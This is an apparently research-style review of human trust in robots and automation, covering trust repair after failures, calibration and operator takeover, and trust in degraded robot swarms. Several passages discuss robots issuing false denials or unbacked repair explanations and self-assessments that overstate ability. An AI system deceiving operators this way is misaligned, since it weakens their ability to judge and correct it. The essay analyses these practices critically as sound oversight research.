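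The type of task may account for some of this drop. Naderi and colleagues write that they randomized the task order, but they present delivery as the first failure and counting as the second. If delivery usually came first, the lower figure also reflects that counting was the less popular task, since 77% of participants preferred to use the robot for deliveries.

Other experiments have followed people through three failures. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, summarises his work with a simulated warehouse, where a robot hands boxes to a participant and sometimes picks the wrong one. After three wrong boxes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. The experiment had 240 participants, according to *Robot* (2023), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information.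 Esterwood measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the result does not show whether the messages had worked after the first failure and then worn off.

The best evidence on whether such messages work at all comes from studies that included a group for whom the robot made no attempt to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". This is a good reason to doubt that the apology alone produced the recovery that Naderi and colleagues measured.

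According to the research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), every kind of verbal repair becomes less effective as failures accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that had used a simpler repair. Compensation may work better after repeated failures. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust. Compensation was the most effective strategy and also reduced people's discomfort.

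### Explanation and denial

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four messages that a robot might give after a failure. Participants played an online game set in a hospital. In each of 60 trials they either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it there by remote control, and then did a counting task. A robot sent alone succeeded 75% of the time. When it failed, an administrator reported the error and the robot gave one of these messages:

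- A short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers.
- A long explanation gave more detail and described a remedy. In one version, a smudge had confused the cameras and a member of staff had since cleaned the lens.
- An apology came with a promise that the failure would not happen again.
- A denial began "I didn't make a mistake" and blamed either wrong room information or an absent recipient.

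Mangalindan and colleagues analysed the results with an input-output hidden Markov model. They assumed that a participant is always in one of two states, high trust or low trust, that can't be observed directly. The state sets the probability that the participant will send the robot alone. The events that follow, including any message, set the probability that the state will change before the next trial.

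| What happened | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure and denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure and short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure and long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

On these figures, the long explanation was the best message for restoring lost trust, and denial was the best for preventing the loss. For a participant with low trust, one successful delivery increased trust more than either message did.

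The estimates come from only 16 people, who completed 960 trials in total. Even if they had sent the robot alone every time, there would have been about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, and those 60 would be split between the two states. The difference between 0.10 and 0.04 may therefore be due to a couple of occasions when someone's trust recovered.

The study also had no condition in which the robot failed and gave no message. Denial preserved more trust than the other three messages, but silence might have preserved as much or more. The long explanation's advantage may have come from describing a remedy, which no other message did, more than from its length. Mangalindan and colleagues also give the remedy as a likely reason. The promise may have been weak because each trial introduced a differently named robot, so participants never saw whether the robot that made the promise kept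 it.

Apologies are also hard to compare across studies because their content varies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six things an apology can contain, including regret, an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise. Naderi and colleagues combined regret with a request for another chance, while Mangalindan and colleagues combined regret with a promise.

The favourable result for denial conflicts with most other evidence. Denials were consistently the least effective repair in Esterwood's work, and *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which they could do worse than no repair. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did.

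The findings may conflict because participants could check the denial in some experiments but not in others. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) also used a warehouse task, and its denial began "I picked the correct box that time". Participants could see that the serial number did not match, so the claim was plainly false. In the hospital game, participants could not check whether the recipient had really been absent. A navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), is consistent with this, since the explanation that repaired trust best attributed the failure to external factors. However, studies cited in *I don't believe you* (2019) found that apologies work better when they accept the blame. If the ability to check does explain the conflict, denial protects trust best when the operator is easiest to deceive, but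 this remains a guess because no experiment appears to have varied whether people can check a denial.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to shift blame away from a robot that was at fault. The scoring in their game gives another reason to avoid it. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand always earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot alone earned only 12.5 points on average. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be the better choice. Participants with high trust nearly always sent it alone anyway. This saved them effort but lowered their expected score, and denial was the message most likely to keep them doing it.

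A similar objection applies to the long explanations, which are only worth having if the repairs they describe are real. Each described a repair done or under way, but the fleet kept failing one delivery in four throughout the game.

A truthful denial, by contrast, tells the operator where to look for the fault. Even then, some loss of trust may be appropriate. If the room information is wrong, the robot is not to blame, but the medicine will not arrive until someone corrects the information. An operator who keeps sending the robot before then is ignoring whether the delivery will work.

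### From volunteers to trained operators

The participants in the main experiments above were not trained operators. Yang and colleagues' participants had four practice trials and finished in about half an hour. Viewers of the robot-arm videos saw the robot work three times and could lose $2 on each bet. Naderi and colleagues recruited students, not construction workers. The experiments are reasonably good evidence of whether a factor raises or lowers a newcomer's trust, at least where they include a proper comparison group, but the sizes of the effects may not be the same for trained operators.

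If people keep something like a running average of a machine's performance, each failure should count for less as their experience grows. Someone who has seen a machine succeed in 15 of 20 trials would lower their estimate of its reliability by 3.6 percentage points after one more failure. With the same success rate over 1,000 trials, the estimate would fall by less than a tenth of a point. This becomes a problem when the machine really gets worse, because the estimate falls too slowly. If a robot made 950 of its first 1,000 turns and then only 10 of the next 20, its average would still be 94%.

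Trained operators probably rely on more than averages. They may recognise a fault from its symptoms, and they can check an explanation against what they know of the machine. This should make good explanations more useful to them and false denials easier to catch. They would also work with the same machine for months and learn whether its earlier messages had been true, which no participant in the hospital game could do.

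People watching a video also cannot step in. Violette and colleagues point out that someone who was present and saw the arm reach for the stapler might stop it. The robot would then have no chance to recover and complete the task, and that person would not see the success that restored other people's confidence.

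## Calibrated trust and the decision to intervene

If a robot has become much worse at its task, its operator should trust it less and may have good reason to take over. To tell whether an operator has lost too much trust or too little, researchers compare that trust with what the robot can do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust varies with capability. If a robot's success rate drops from 95% to 50% and the operator's trust hardly moves, resolution is low. An operator who overrates a robot by 20 percentage points whatever its condition has good resolution but poor calibration.

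Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function or mode of a system according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings rather than the machine. With low temporal specificity, it responds only to long-term changes.

A hypothetical delivery robot crosses a factory yard using a camera that works by day and fails in the dark. The robot completes 98% of its deliveries by day and 40% at night. An operator who steers it by hand, using a separate thermal camera, completes 80% at any hour. If half of the deliveries are at night, the robot alone completes 69% overall. An operator whose trust matched that figure exactly would always steer by hand and complete 80 of every 100 deliveries. An operator who steered by hand only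 at night would complete 89.

If only a fifth of the deliveries take place at night, the robot's overall success rate is 86%. An operator who relies on that figure makes the opposite mistake and leaves the robot alone day and night, so 8 of every 20 night deliveries arrive instead of 16. A single level of trust can therefore be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. Functional specificity also helps. If the robot unloads parcels by touch, the operator can steer it across the dark yard and then let it unload by itself.

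The inertia of trust reduces its temporal specificity. When trust carries over from one delivery to the next, the operator will trust the robot too much just after nightfall and too little just after dawn. An operator who knows that darkness degrades the robot's performance can avoid both errors without waiting for a failure.

People's trust is not always this specific. In the two process-control studies mentioned earlier, a fault in one controller left trust in independent controllers intact. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 experimental papers, describes two later studies in which trust fell more widely. In one, the failure of a subsystem lowered trust in the whole system, and in the other, one inaccurate system lowered trust in similar systems that worked independently.

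Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, and researchers call the behaviours that may follow misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse in 1997 as overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse, as Lee and See summarise the same paper, covers the failures that occur when people reject what automation can do. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. For disuse, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

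### When taking over is the right response

Someone deciding whether to intervene has to compare the machine with the alternative. In the following example, an operator succeeds at 80% of tasks by hand, and a robot that used to succeed at 95% has become worse. All tasks are equally important, and the operator chooses whichever option they believe will succeed more often.

| Robot's real success rate | Rate the operator believes | What the operator does | Successes per 100 tasks | Successes lost by the choice |
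| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | Takes over | 80 | 0 |
| 70% | 95% | Leaves the robot alone | 70 | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | Takes over | 80 | 10 |
| 90% | 85% | Leaves the robot alone | 90 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | Takes over | 80 | 0 |

When the robot's reliability falls to 70%, taking over gains 10 successes per 100 tasks. When it falls only to 90% but the operator believes it has fallen to 50%, taking over loses 10. The robot has become worse in both cases, so telling operators to take over after any drop in reliability would be bad advice.

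The last row shows that an operator can misjudge the robot's success rate by 20 percentage points without any loss. An error in trust affects the result only if the operator places the robot on the wrong side of the operator's own 80% success rate. The loss is then the difference between the robot's real success rate and 80%. If the robot succeeds at 81% of tasks and the operator believes it succeeds at 79%, taking over is a mistake, but it loses only one success in 100.

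An operator who wrongly takes over may also have no way of discovering the mistake, because they can't observe the robot's 90% success rate while doing the work by hand. An operator who wrongly leaves the robot alone will see it fail. Distrust may therefore last longer than overtrust unless the operator tries the robot again from time to time.

Real decisions need a different threshold if some failures are worse than others or if manual work has a downside. In the hospital delivery game, the points at stake put the threshold at about 87%. Taking over can also use up time the operator needs for another task. Operators with calibrated trust know how good the machine is, but they also need to know how bad a failure would be and how well they would do the task themselves.

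The argument for making calibration a design goal has three premises:

1. People's reliance on a system follows their trust in it.
2. Trust can track the system's capability.
3. People and machines perform better together when trust matches capability.

If all three are true, helping operators to calibrate their trust should reduce both misuse and disuse.

### Whether reliance follows trust

The first premise leaves out the operator's self-confidence. In Lee and Moray's 1994 study with their simulated pasteurization plant, operators tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. By this account, an operator who expects to succeed 80% of the time should leave the robot in control when their estimate of its success rate falls from 95% to 85%, but should take over when that estimate falls from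 85% to 75%.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Suppose the operator in the table knows that the robot succeeds at 90% of tasks but wrongly believes they could manage 95% by hand. They will take over and lose 10 successes per 100 tasks, even though their trust in the robot is accurate. A designer who saw only the takeover might try to raise the operator's trust in the robot instead of correcting the operator's view of their own skill.

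Some evidence for the first premise comes from people at work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 British railway signallers who had used an automated route-setting system for at least five years. The signallers could let the system set routes for trains, disable it on part of the track, or set a route themselves before it did. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. Interventions took up 9% of their time on average, ranging from 1% to 19%.

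Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had worked at the same workstations under similar traffic. Signallers who intervened less agreed more strongly that they trusted the system and understood how it worked. Trust did not differ between those who monitored more and those who monitored less, although in the process-control experiments monitoring had increased as trust fell.

Balfe and colleagues compared just eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened often. They tested each questionnaire item separately, so some differences could have arisen by chance. But seven of the 19 items differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one. The link between trust and intervention is probably real, but its cause is unclear. A signaller who understands the system may trust it more and also see fewer reasons to step in.

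Balfe and colleagues describe these interventions as disuse. That seems too broad, because a signaller who sets a better route than the system would have chosen has made good use of both the automation and their own judgement. To identify disuse, an observer would need to know what the automation would have done without the intervention.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes in more detail the experiments in which Robinette and Wagner saw trust fall after a single failure in a time-critical navigation task. Participants recruited online went through two virtual mazes and decided before each one whether to let a robot guide them. In one version, they could earn up to a dollar extra by finishing quickly. In another, they were asked to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit in time.

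After the robot had guided them badly once, participants' decisions to follow it fell by 50% in the emergency version, which roughly matched the fall in their reported trust. In the bonus version, they fell by only 30%. Wagner and colleagues concluded from the participants' comments that some who no longer trusted the robot still used it because they thought it was better than no guide. This supports Lee and Moray's version of the premise, since these people had little confidence in finding the way alone.

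Behaviour was very different when Wagner and colleagues staged an evacuation in a real building. A robot secretly controlled by an experimenter led each participant to a meeting room. For some participants, it first went round in circles in another room. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot directed them away from the route they had used to enter and contradicted an emergency exit sign. Of the 29 who had seen the robot make a mistake, 27 followed it or stood beside it. All 13 who had seen no mistake followed it.

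People appear to have relied on a robot they had reason to distrust, but the study gives only weak evidence about whether they trusted it when they decided to follow it. When the experimenters later asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Participants may have inferred their trust from what they had just done, which is the reverse of what the first premise assumes.

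Many participants also did not notice the exit sign, so they could not weigh the robot's route against another. Others said that they had not felt in immediate danger, or treated the risk as part of the experiment. Participants may also not have taken the robot's detour on the way to the meeting room as evidence of how it would behave in a fire. That would be a misplaced case of functional specificity, because the robot was doing much the same thing both times.

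Wagner and colleagues point out that evacuees, unlike operators, cannot take control of the robot. They can only decide whether to follow it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how a trained supervisor would react to a faulty machine. It does suggest that a fall in trust will not lead someone to intervene if they do not notice an alternative. An operator who has practised taking over and has the controls within reach is less likely to miss that alternative.

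### Whether trust can track capability

Wischnewski and colleagues found in their survey that people can usually tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. But they also describe experiments with low resolution, in which people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. One study found that people reacted slowly to changes in reliability and overreacted to drops. They judged a system whose reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% to be less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. An operator with this bias might take over from a degraded robot that still does the job better than the operator could.

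Calibrating trust requires an operator to distinguish good performance from bad, which is different from starting with low trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who are more inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

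A robot can help by reporting how well it expects to do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested such reports with 155 people online. Participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch at any time between steering it by hand and letting it drive itself. Debris knocked the self-driving robot off course, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants saw only the area around the robot and the parts of the map they had already explored.

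Before a task, the robot simulated its own drive 100 times. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost one point per move and 100 points for falling into a crater. The self-assessment compared the scores above zero with those below it, giving more weight to scores further from zero. For example, if 75 runs scored +80 and 25 scored −110, the upper part would be 60 (0.75 × 80) and the lower part 27.5 (0.25 × 110), a ratio of about 2.2. The robot converted the result into one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good", and reported it to the participant as its confidence in reaching the goal.

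Participants steered more when the robot reported low confidence and left it alone more when it reported high confidence. They failed significantly fewer tasks with these reports than without them. They also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because they took a poor rating as a sign that the task was hard. Participants lost five bonus points for a failure and three for giving up, so abandoning a task was sensible if the robot would otherwise fail more than 60% of the time.

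Conlon and colleagues call the effect on task outcomes moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1), but their test statistic and sample size imply a rather small value of about 0.15. They also treated the 904 tasks as independent, although each participant completed several. The reports probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the very low p-value suggests.

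Average trust did not change significantly. The paper's abstract reports small increases in self-reported trust, but the p-values were 0.06 for the robot's perceived capability and 0.25 for its perceived reliability. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a later conference paper, reports increased trust in what may be the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

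A rise in average trust would not be a good sign of calibration, because accurate reports should raise trust before easy tasks and lower it before hard ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only after a set of four tasks, so the study could not show whether their trust followed the robot's ability from task to task. However, their use of manual control did follow the reports.

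Participants also tended to act on inaccurate reports from robots that chose their rating at random. By contrast, Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people quickly disregarded false information about a system's reliability and went by what they observed. The results may differ because participants in the robot study had only a few tasks in which to learn that the reports were worthless.

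A degraded robot may produce a false report even when the report is not chosen at random. In half of the study's conditions, the robot moved at random about half the time to imitate poor driving, but according to the description of the method, the self-assessment simulated the normal driving policy. If this was also true of the robots that drove badly, their supposedly informed reports described a robot that drove better than the one on the screen. Similarly, if the robot whose camera fails at night has a model of the world that does not include darkness, its report will be just as confident at night as during the day.

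Even an accurate report can go out of date during a task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, propose a way for a robot to decide when to assess itself again. It works as follows:

- Before the task, the robot simulates the whole run, saves what it expects to observe at each step, and reports its confidence.
- During the task, it compares each observation with the saved prediction. It computes a "surprise index" by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes that the model considered less likely than the one observed. An index near zero means that almost nothing less likely could have happened.
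- The robot does this for each quantity that the designer has chosen to monitor, such as its position, and takes the lowest value.
- If that value falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state and issues a new report.

This saves computing power because the robot repeats the simulation only when something unexpected has happened. Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulated and real navigation, but a person took part only in a small demonstration. An important limit is that the robot's model may not include the cause of the surprise. For example, the robot may detect that it is drifting in the dark, but simulate the rest of the journey as if it were daylight and report high confidence again.

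### Whether matched trust improves performance

The third premise is plausible, but most calibration experiments do not test it directly. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers usually compare average trust in a highly reliable system with that in a less reliable one, and take higher trust in the first as a sign of calibration. Participants could pass this test while overtrusting both systems or distrusting both.

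It is also unclear when a trust rating matches a success rate. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust in the aid that was right 70% of the time averaged 57 out of 100. This does not necessarily show that people trusted the aid too little, because a rating of 57 may not mean that they expected it to be right 57% of the time. The takeover example above avoids this problem by assuming that the operator has a belief about the robot's success rate, but experimenters seldom ask people for that belief.

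Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that compared people's reliance with the level that would have produced the best result. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned rewards for speed and accuracy. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The experimenters calculated the ideal number of images to delegate and counted departures from it in either direction. This measure is the most useful one for preventing bad takeovers, but it doesn't show whether trust, self-confidence or workload caused them.

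The better evidence for the third premise comes from experiments in which people learned what a system could not do. The survey describes a study of automated driving by Khastgir and colleagues, in which knowing a vehicle's capabilities and limits increased people's trust in it even when it was not very capable, yet accidents with the less capable vehicle decreased. These drivers may have learned when to trust the vehicle and when to watch it, which an overall trust rating would not show. If so, temporal specificity improved safety more than the general level of trust did.

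Performance can remain steady when trust falls, according to the same survey. In Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant, chronic faults lowered trust but not performance. Operators apparently learned to compensate with their own skill, which increased their workload. Measuring only the plant's output would miss this extra work, which might matter a great deal on a long shift.

The third premise seems sound if the operator also knows their own ability and can act in time. The size of the benefit outside the laboratory is much less certain, because none of the studies in the survey took place in the field and only a few recruited experts.

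### The case for responsive automation

John Lee, who wrote the 2004 review with Katrina See, has since argued for a different goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) write that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than maximise or even calibrate trust. Designers should do this by building automation that responds to the people who work with it, a quality Chiou and Lee call responsivity.

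They attribute the change to automation becoming more capable and organisations becoming less hierarchical. The operator is therefore turning into what they call a co-operator, who both affects the machine and is affected by it. Researchers studying calibration mostly examine how the machine affects the person. In their view, this work neglects how people can influence automation, and whether the whole system cooperates well and recovers from trouble. Their framework covers the situation in which people decide, the signs that people and machines exchange, the sequence of their interactions, and the strategies they follow.

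Chiou and Lee also suggest that the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability. A possible example is a railway route-setting system that gives priority to an express train when the signaller wants to hold that train so that passengers can change from a late local service. The system works as designed and the signaller knows what it will do, so better calibration would not help. The signaller needs a way to make the system take the connection into account, but can only disable the system on that section or set the route before it does.

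Chiou and Lee have the better answer here, because a responsive system could make the intervention unnecessary. A defender of calibration could reply that a system's capability is always relative to someone's goals. Lee and See define trust in terms of the person's own goals, so a signaller with calibrated trust would not rely on the system to protect the connection. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it only helps the signaller decide when to intervene, and the same conflict will return with the next late train.

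The defender has a stronger case when the robot's performance degrades. Even a very responsive robot can have a broken camera, and the operator still has to decide whether it will do the next task better than they would. People can also overrate responsivity, as they can any other capability. An operator might tell the delivery robot to be careful at night and then stop watching it, although driving more slowly does not help a robot that cannot see. To avoid that mistake, the operator needs calibrated trust in how well the robot responds.

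In some calibration research, the machine also adapts to the person. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish static methods, which give everyone the same information, from adaptive ones, which respond to how a person is using the system. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people received a cue only when they relied too much or too little on an automated aid. They performed better than people who saw information about the aid's performance all the time. Other systems change their own decisions based on an estimate of the operator's trust.

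These adaptive methods address part of Chiou and Lee's criticism, but they usually keep the designer's idea of correct reliance as the standard, so the person can't use the cue to tell the aid that it is pursuing the wrong goal. But a system without such a standard could respond to falling trust just by trying to win it back. A delivery robot that slowed down and apologised whenever its operator became wary might seem cooperative but keep losing parcels in the dark.

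## Trust in a group of robots when some members degrade

An operator can learn a lot about a single robot by watching whether it makes its turns. Watching a swarm is much less informative, because a few members can fail without doing much harm and a healthy swarm can look disorderly for some time after each command.

### Why a working swarm can look wrong

Li (2019), in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, gives two reasons why swarms are hard to supervise. Their behaviour is nonlinear, so people have trouble perceiving what state a swarm is in or how well it is doing. Operators also can't steer individual robots and can only influence the group as a whole. Both problems add delay between a command and any visible result.

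*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) shows where the delay comes from. In the experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find coloured targets. When the operator broadcast a heading, each robot interpreted it with a random error because its estimate of its own orientation was inexact. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'.

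Suppose, with made-up values, that an operator sends three robots in a row towards 0°. The outer robots can sense only the middle one, which can sense both.

| Time since the command | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | −30° | 0° | 60° |
| 2 seconds | −15° | 10° | 30° |
| 4 seconds | −2.5° | 8.3° | 20° |
| 6 seconds | 2.9° | 8.6° | 14.2° |
| Eventually | 8.6° | 8.6° | 8.6° |

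At first the outer robots move in directions 90° apart, and an operator might reasonably think one of them is broken. Six seconds later their directions differ by 11°. The group settles slightly off the requested course, as Walker and colleagues say usually happens. But if the operator sends a new heading after only two seconds, every robot misreads that one too and the disorder starts again.

Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator may do better to leave a swarm alone for a while after giving it a command, so its behaviour can stabilise. They contrast it with "neglect tolerance", how long an operator can ignore an independent robot before performance suffers.

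The evidence comes from comparing operators who saw the swarm live with operators who faced a 10-second delay in each direction. The delay made operators wait, so they sent an average of 17.8 commands instead of 27.8. Their swarms were better connected (0.111 against 0.084 on a measure of how well the robots were linked), but they found fewer targets, 16.7 against 19.9. When delayed operators had a display that predicted where the robots would be, they found 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the result without a delay.

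This experiment supports the claim that less frequent commands keep a swarm together, but not the claim that waiting helps it find more targets. The better evidence on timing concerns swarms that have to switch goals. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, cite earlier work in which giving the new command immediately did not always get the swarm to its new goal soonest. In their own experiment, people learned to approximate the best moment to give the command, and they could perform better with displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement.

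Neglect benevolence complicates the usual link between trust and intervention. Someone who loses trust in a robot arm can usually stop it without making matters worse. A swarm operator needs enough trust to wait through some disorder, but not so much that they ignore disorder that persists.

### What operators go by

*Predicting trust in human control of swarms via inverse reinforcement learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that operators directing a swarm in a search mission based their trust more on the swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance, which they could not clearly perceive. Their trust ratings during the task were most strongly associated with how well the robots' headings were aligned and how thinly the robots were spread.

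In that experiment the operator chose every heading. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots with Varied Levels*, a 2018 follow-up by Nam, Li and colleagues, added two arrangements with more autonomy. Twenty people with no experience of swarms supervised 32 simulated robots as they searched a 200-by-200-metre area for 100 hidden targets. Each person completed three five-minute trials in each arrangement and rated their trust from −10 to 10 at least every 30 seconds.

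| Who chose the heading | Average trust | Targets found | Correlation of trust with current performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | 5.1 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Operator and algorithm in turn | 4.0 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| The search algorithm | 2.6 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

Nam and colleagues suggest that trust was lowest with the algorithm because people disliked having no control. But the algorithm also found a quarter fewer targets than the operators did, so participants may have trusted it less because they noticed it was worse. The results from the mixed arrangement favour the first explanation, since people could always take over and their trust was about the same whether the operator or the algorithm was steering (4.1 and 3.7).

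Trust tracked performance best when people only monitored. Nam and colleagues think this is because monitoring left people with spare attention, and note that the result contradicts earlier work in which more automation made operators less aware of the situation. In their mixed arrangement, the correlation between trust and performance was also higher while the algorithm steered (0.27) than while the operator did (0.12, not significant). These relationships are still weak. A correlation of 0.14 means that performance accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust.

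The correlations may understate how sensibly people behaved, for two reasons. Trust has inertia, so it would lag behind performance even if an operator judged performance perfectly. Also, a healthy swarm finds no targets when it crosses empty ground, so an operator who rightly keeps trusting it there lowers the correlation. For the same reason, it is reasonable to judge the swarm by its appearance, which may reveal more about the robots' condition than a count of targets does.

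The same swarm appearance can mean different things depending on who is steering. Nam and colleagues classed commands that expressed dissatisfaction with the swarm itself as interventions. When operators did all the steering, they intervened while the robots' headings were less aligned and the swarm was more compact. In the mixed arrangement, they intervened while the swarm was more aligned and more spread out. Trust was slightly lower during interventions in both cases (4.8 against 5.1 when operators did all the steering). The very high statistical significance of these differences means little, because the analysis counted every sixtieth of a second as a separate observation.

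In the mixed arrangement, either the operator or the system could change the degree of autonomy. The interface displayed an alert if the swarm had found three targets or fewer in the last 15 seconds. If this went on for 10 seconds, the system recommended switching between manual and autonomous search, and it made the switch itself after another 10 seconds unless the operator had already done so. Average trust was 1.9 when operators made the switch and 4.0 when the system did.

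This is fairly good evidence that low trust makes people act sooner, because almost all the switches people made also followed a recommendation. It does not show that they took control from a swarm they distrusted, since the average combines switches in both directions. Participants also rated the swarm and the interface together, so some may have distrusted the alerts. Operators with lower trust overall did not switch more often.

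### Distrust that spreads from one part to the rest

Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose cruise control fails while its other driver aids keep working. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the other aids. Researchers call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect or the contagion effect.

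Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people judge each automated aid separately or judge them together. During a simulated drone flight, 36 participants watched two gauges, each with its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression of reliability and apply it to both aids. They were also doing a tracking task, and one impression takes less effort to maintain than two. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, found evidence of the same effect in a more realistic task with several drones.

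How a system presents itself can affect whether one part's failure changes trust in the other parts. In Lopez et al.'s experiment, a failing part changed trust in every part when they all shared one voice, but only trust in that part when there were four voices. A swarm resembles the one-voice system because its members usually look alike and the operator commands them as a unit.

### Swarms that lose some of their robots

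In a 2020 experiment by a group led by August Capiola of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, participants watched six recordings of a robot swarm searching for targets and rated how willing they would be to rely on it in future. The swarm lost 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% or 50% of its robots. Participants were more willing to rely on swarms that had lost 5% or 15% than on those that had lost 20% or 50%.

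*Is something amiss?* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2021) includes a note that appears to refer to this experiment. It reports that people least trusted the swarms that had lost the most robots, even though those swarms collected the most targets. The participants knew that the aim was to collect targets, so the visible damage seems to have affected their trust more than the number of targets collected.

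The 2020 participants only watched and had nothing at stake. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (2021), Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues therefore let 23 people intervene and paid them 10 cents per target. Each three-minute trial began with a swarm of 256 robots. After one minute, some of them failed and a panel announced this. Participants could give the swarm one new heading at any time, and the researchers took a long wait before that command as a sign of reliance.

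| Robots lost | Perceived trustworthiness (1–5) | Intention to rely (1–5) | Seconds before the command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

Losing more robots had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. The ratings mostly moved in the expected direction, but the pandemic stopped data collection early, so the sample could easily have been too small to detect an effect of the size observed. Participants' waiting times were almost unrelated to their intention to rely on the swarm (a correlation of −0.10).

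Waiting time is a poor measure of reliance here, so this result does not show that trust has no effect on reliance on swarms. Because of neglect benevolence, someone who doubts the swarm may still wait for it to settle before sending a command. Participants also had only one command, which gave them a reason to save it, whereas someone who trusted the swarm completely might use it at once to send the robots towards more targets.

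*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020) reports an experiment in which trust helped predict reliance, measured by whether people supervising a swarm accepted or rejected what it did. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted correct results more often but rejected wrong ones less often. Reliability had no significant effect on response time, which is a reason to doubt that response time reveals much about reliance.

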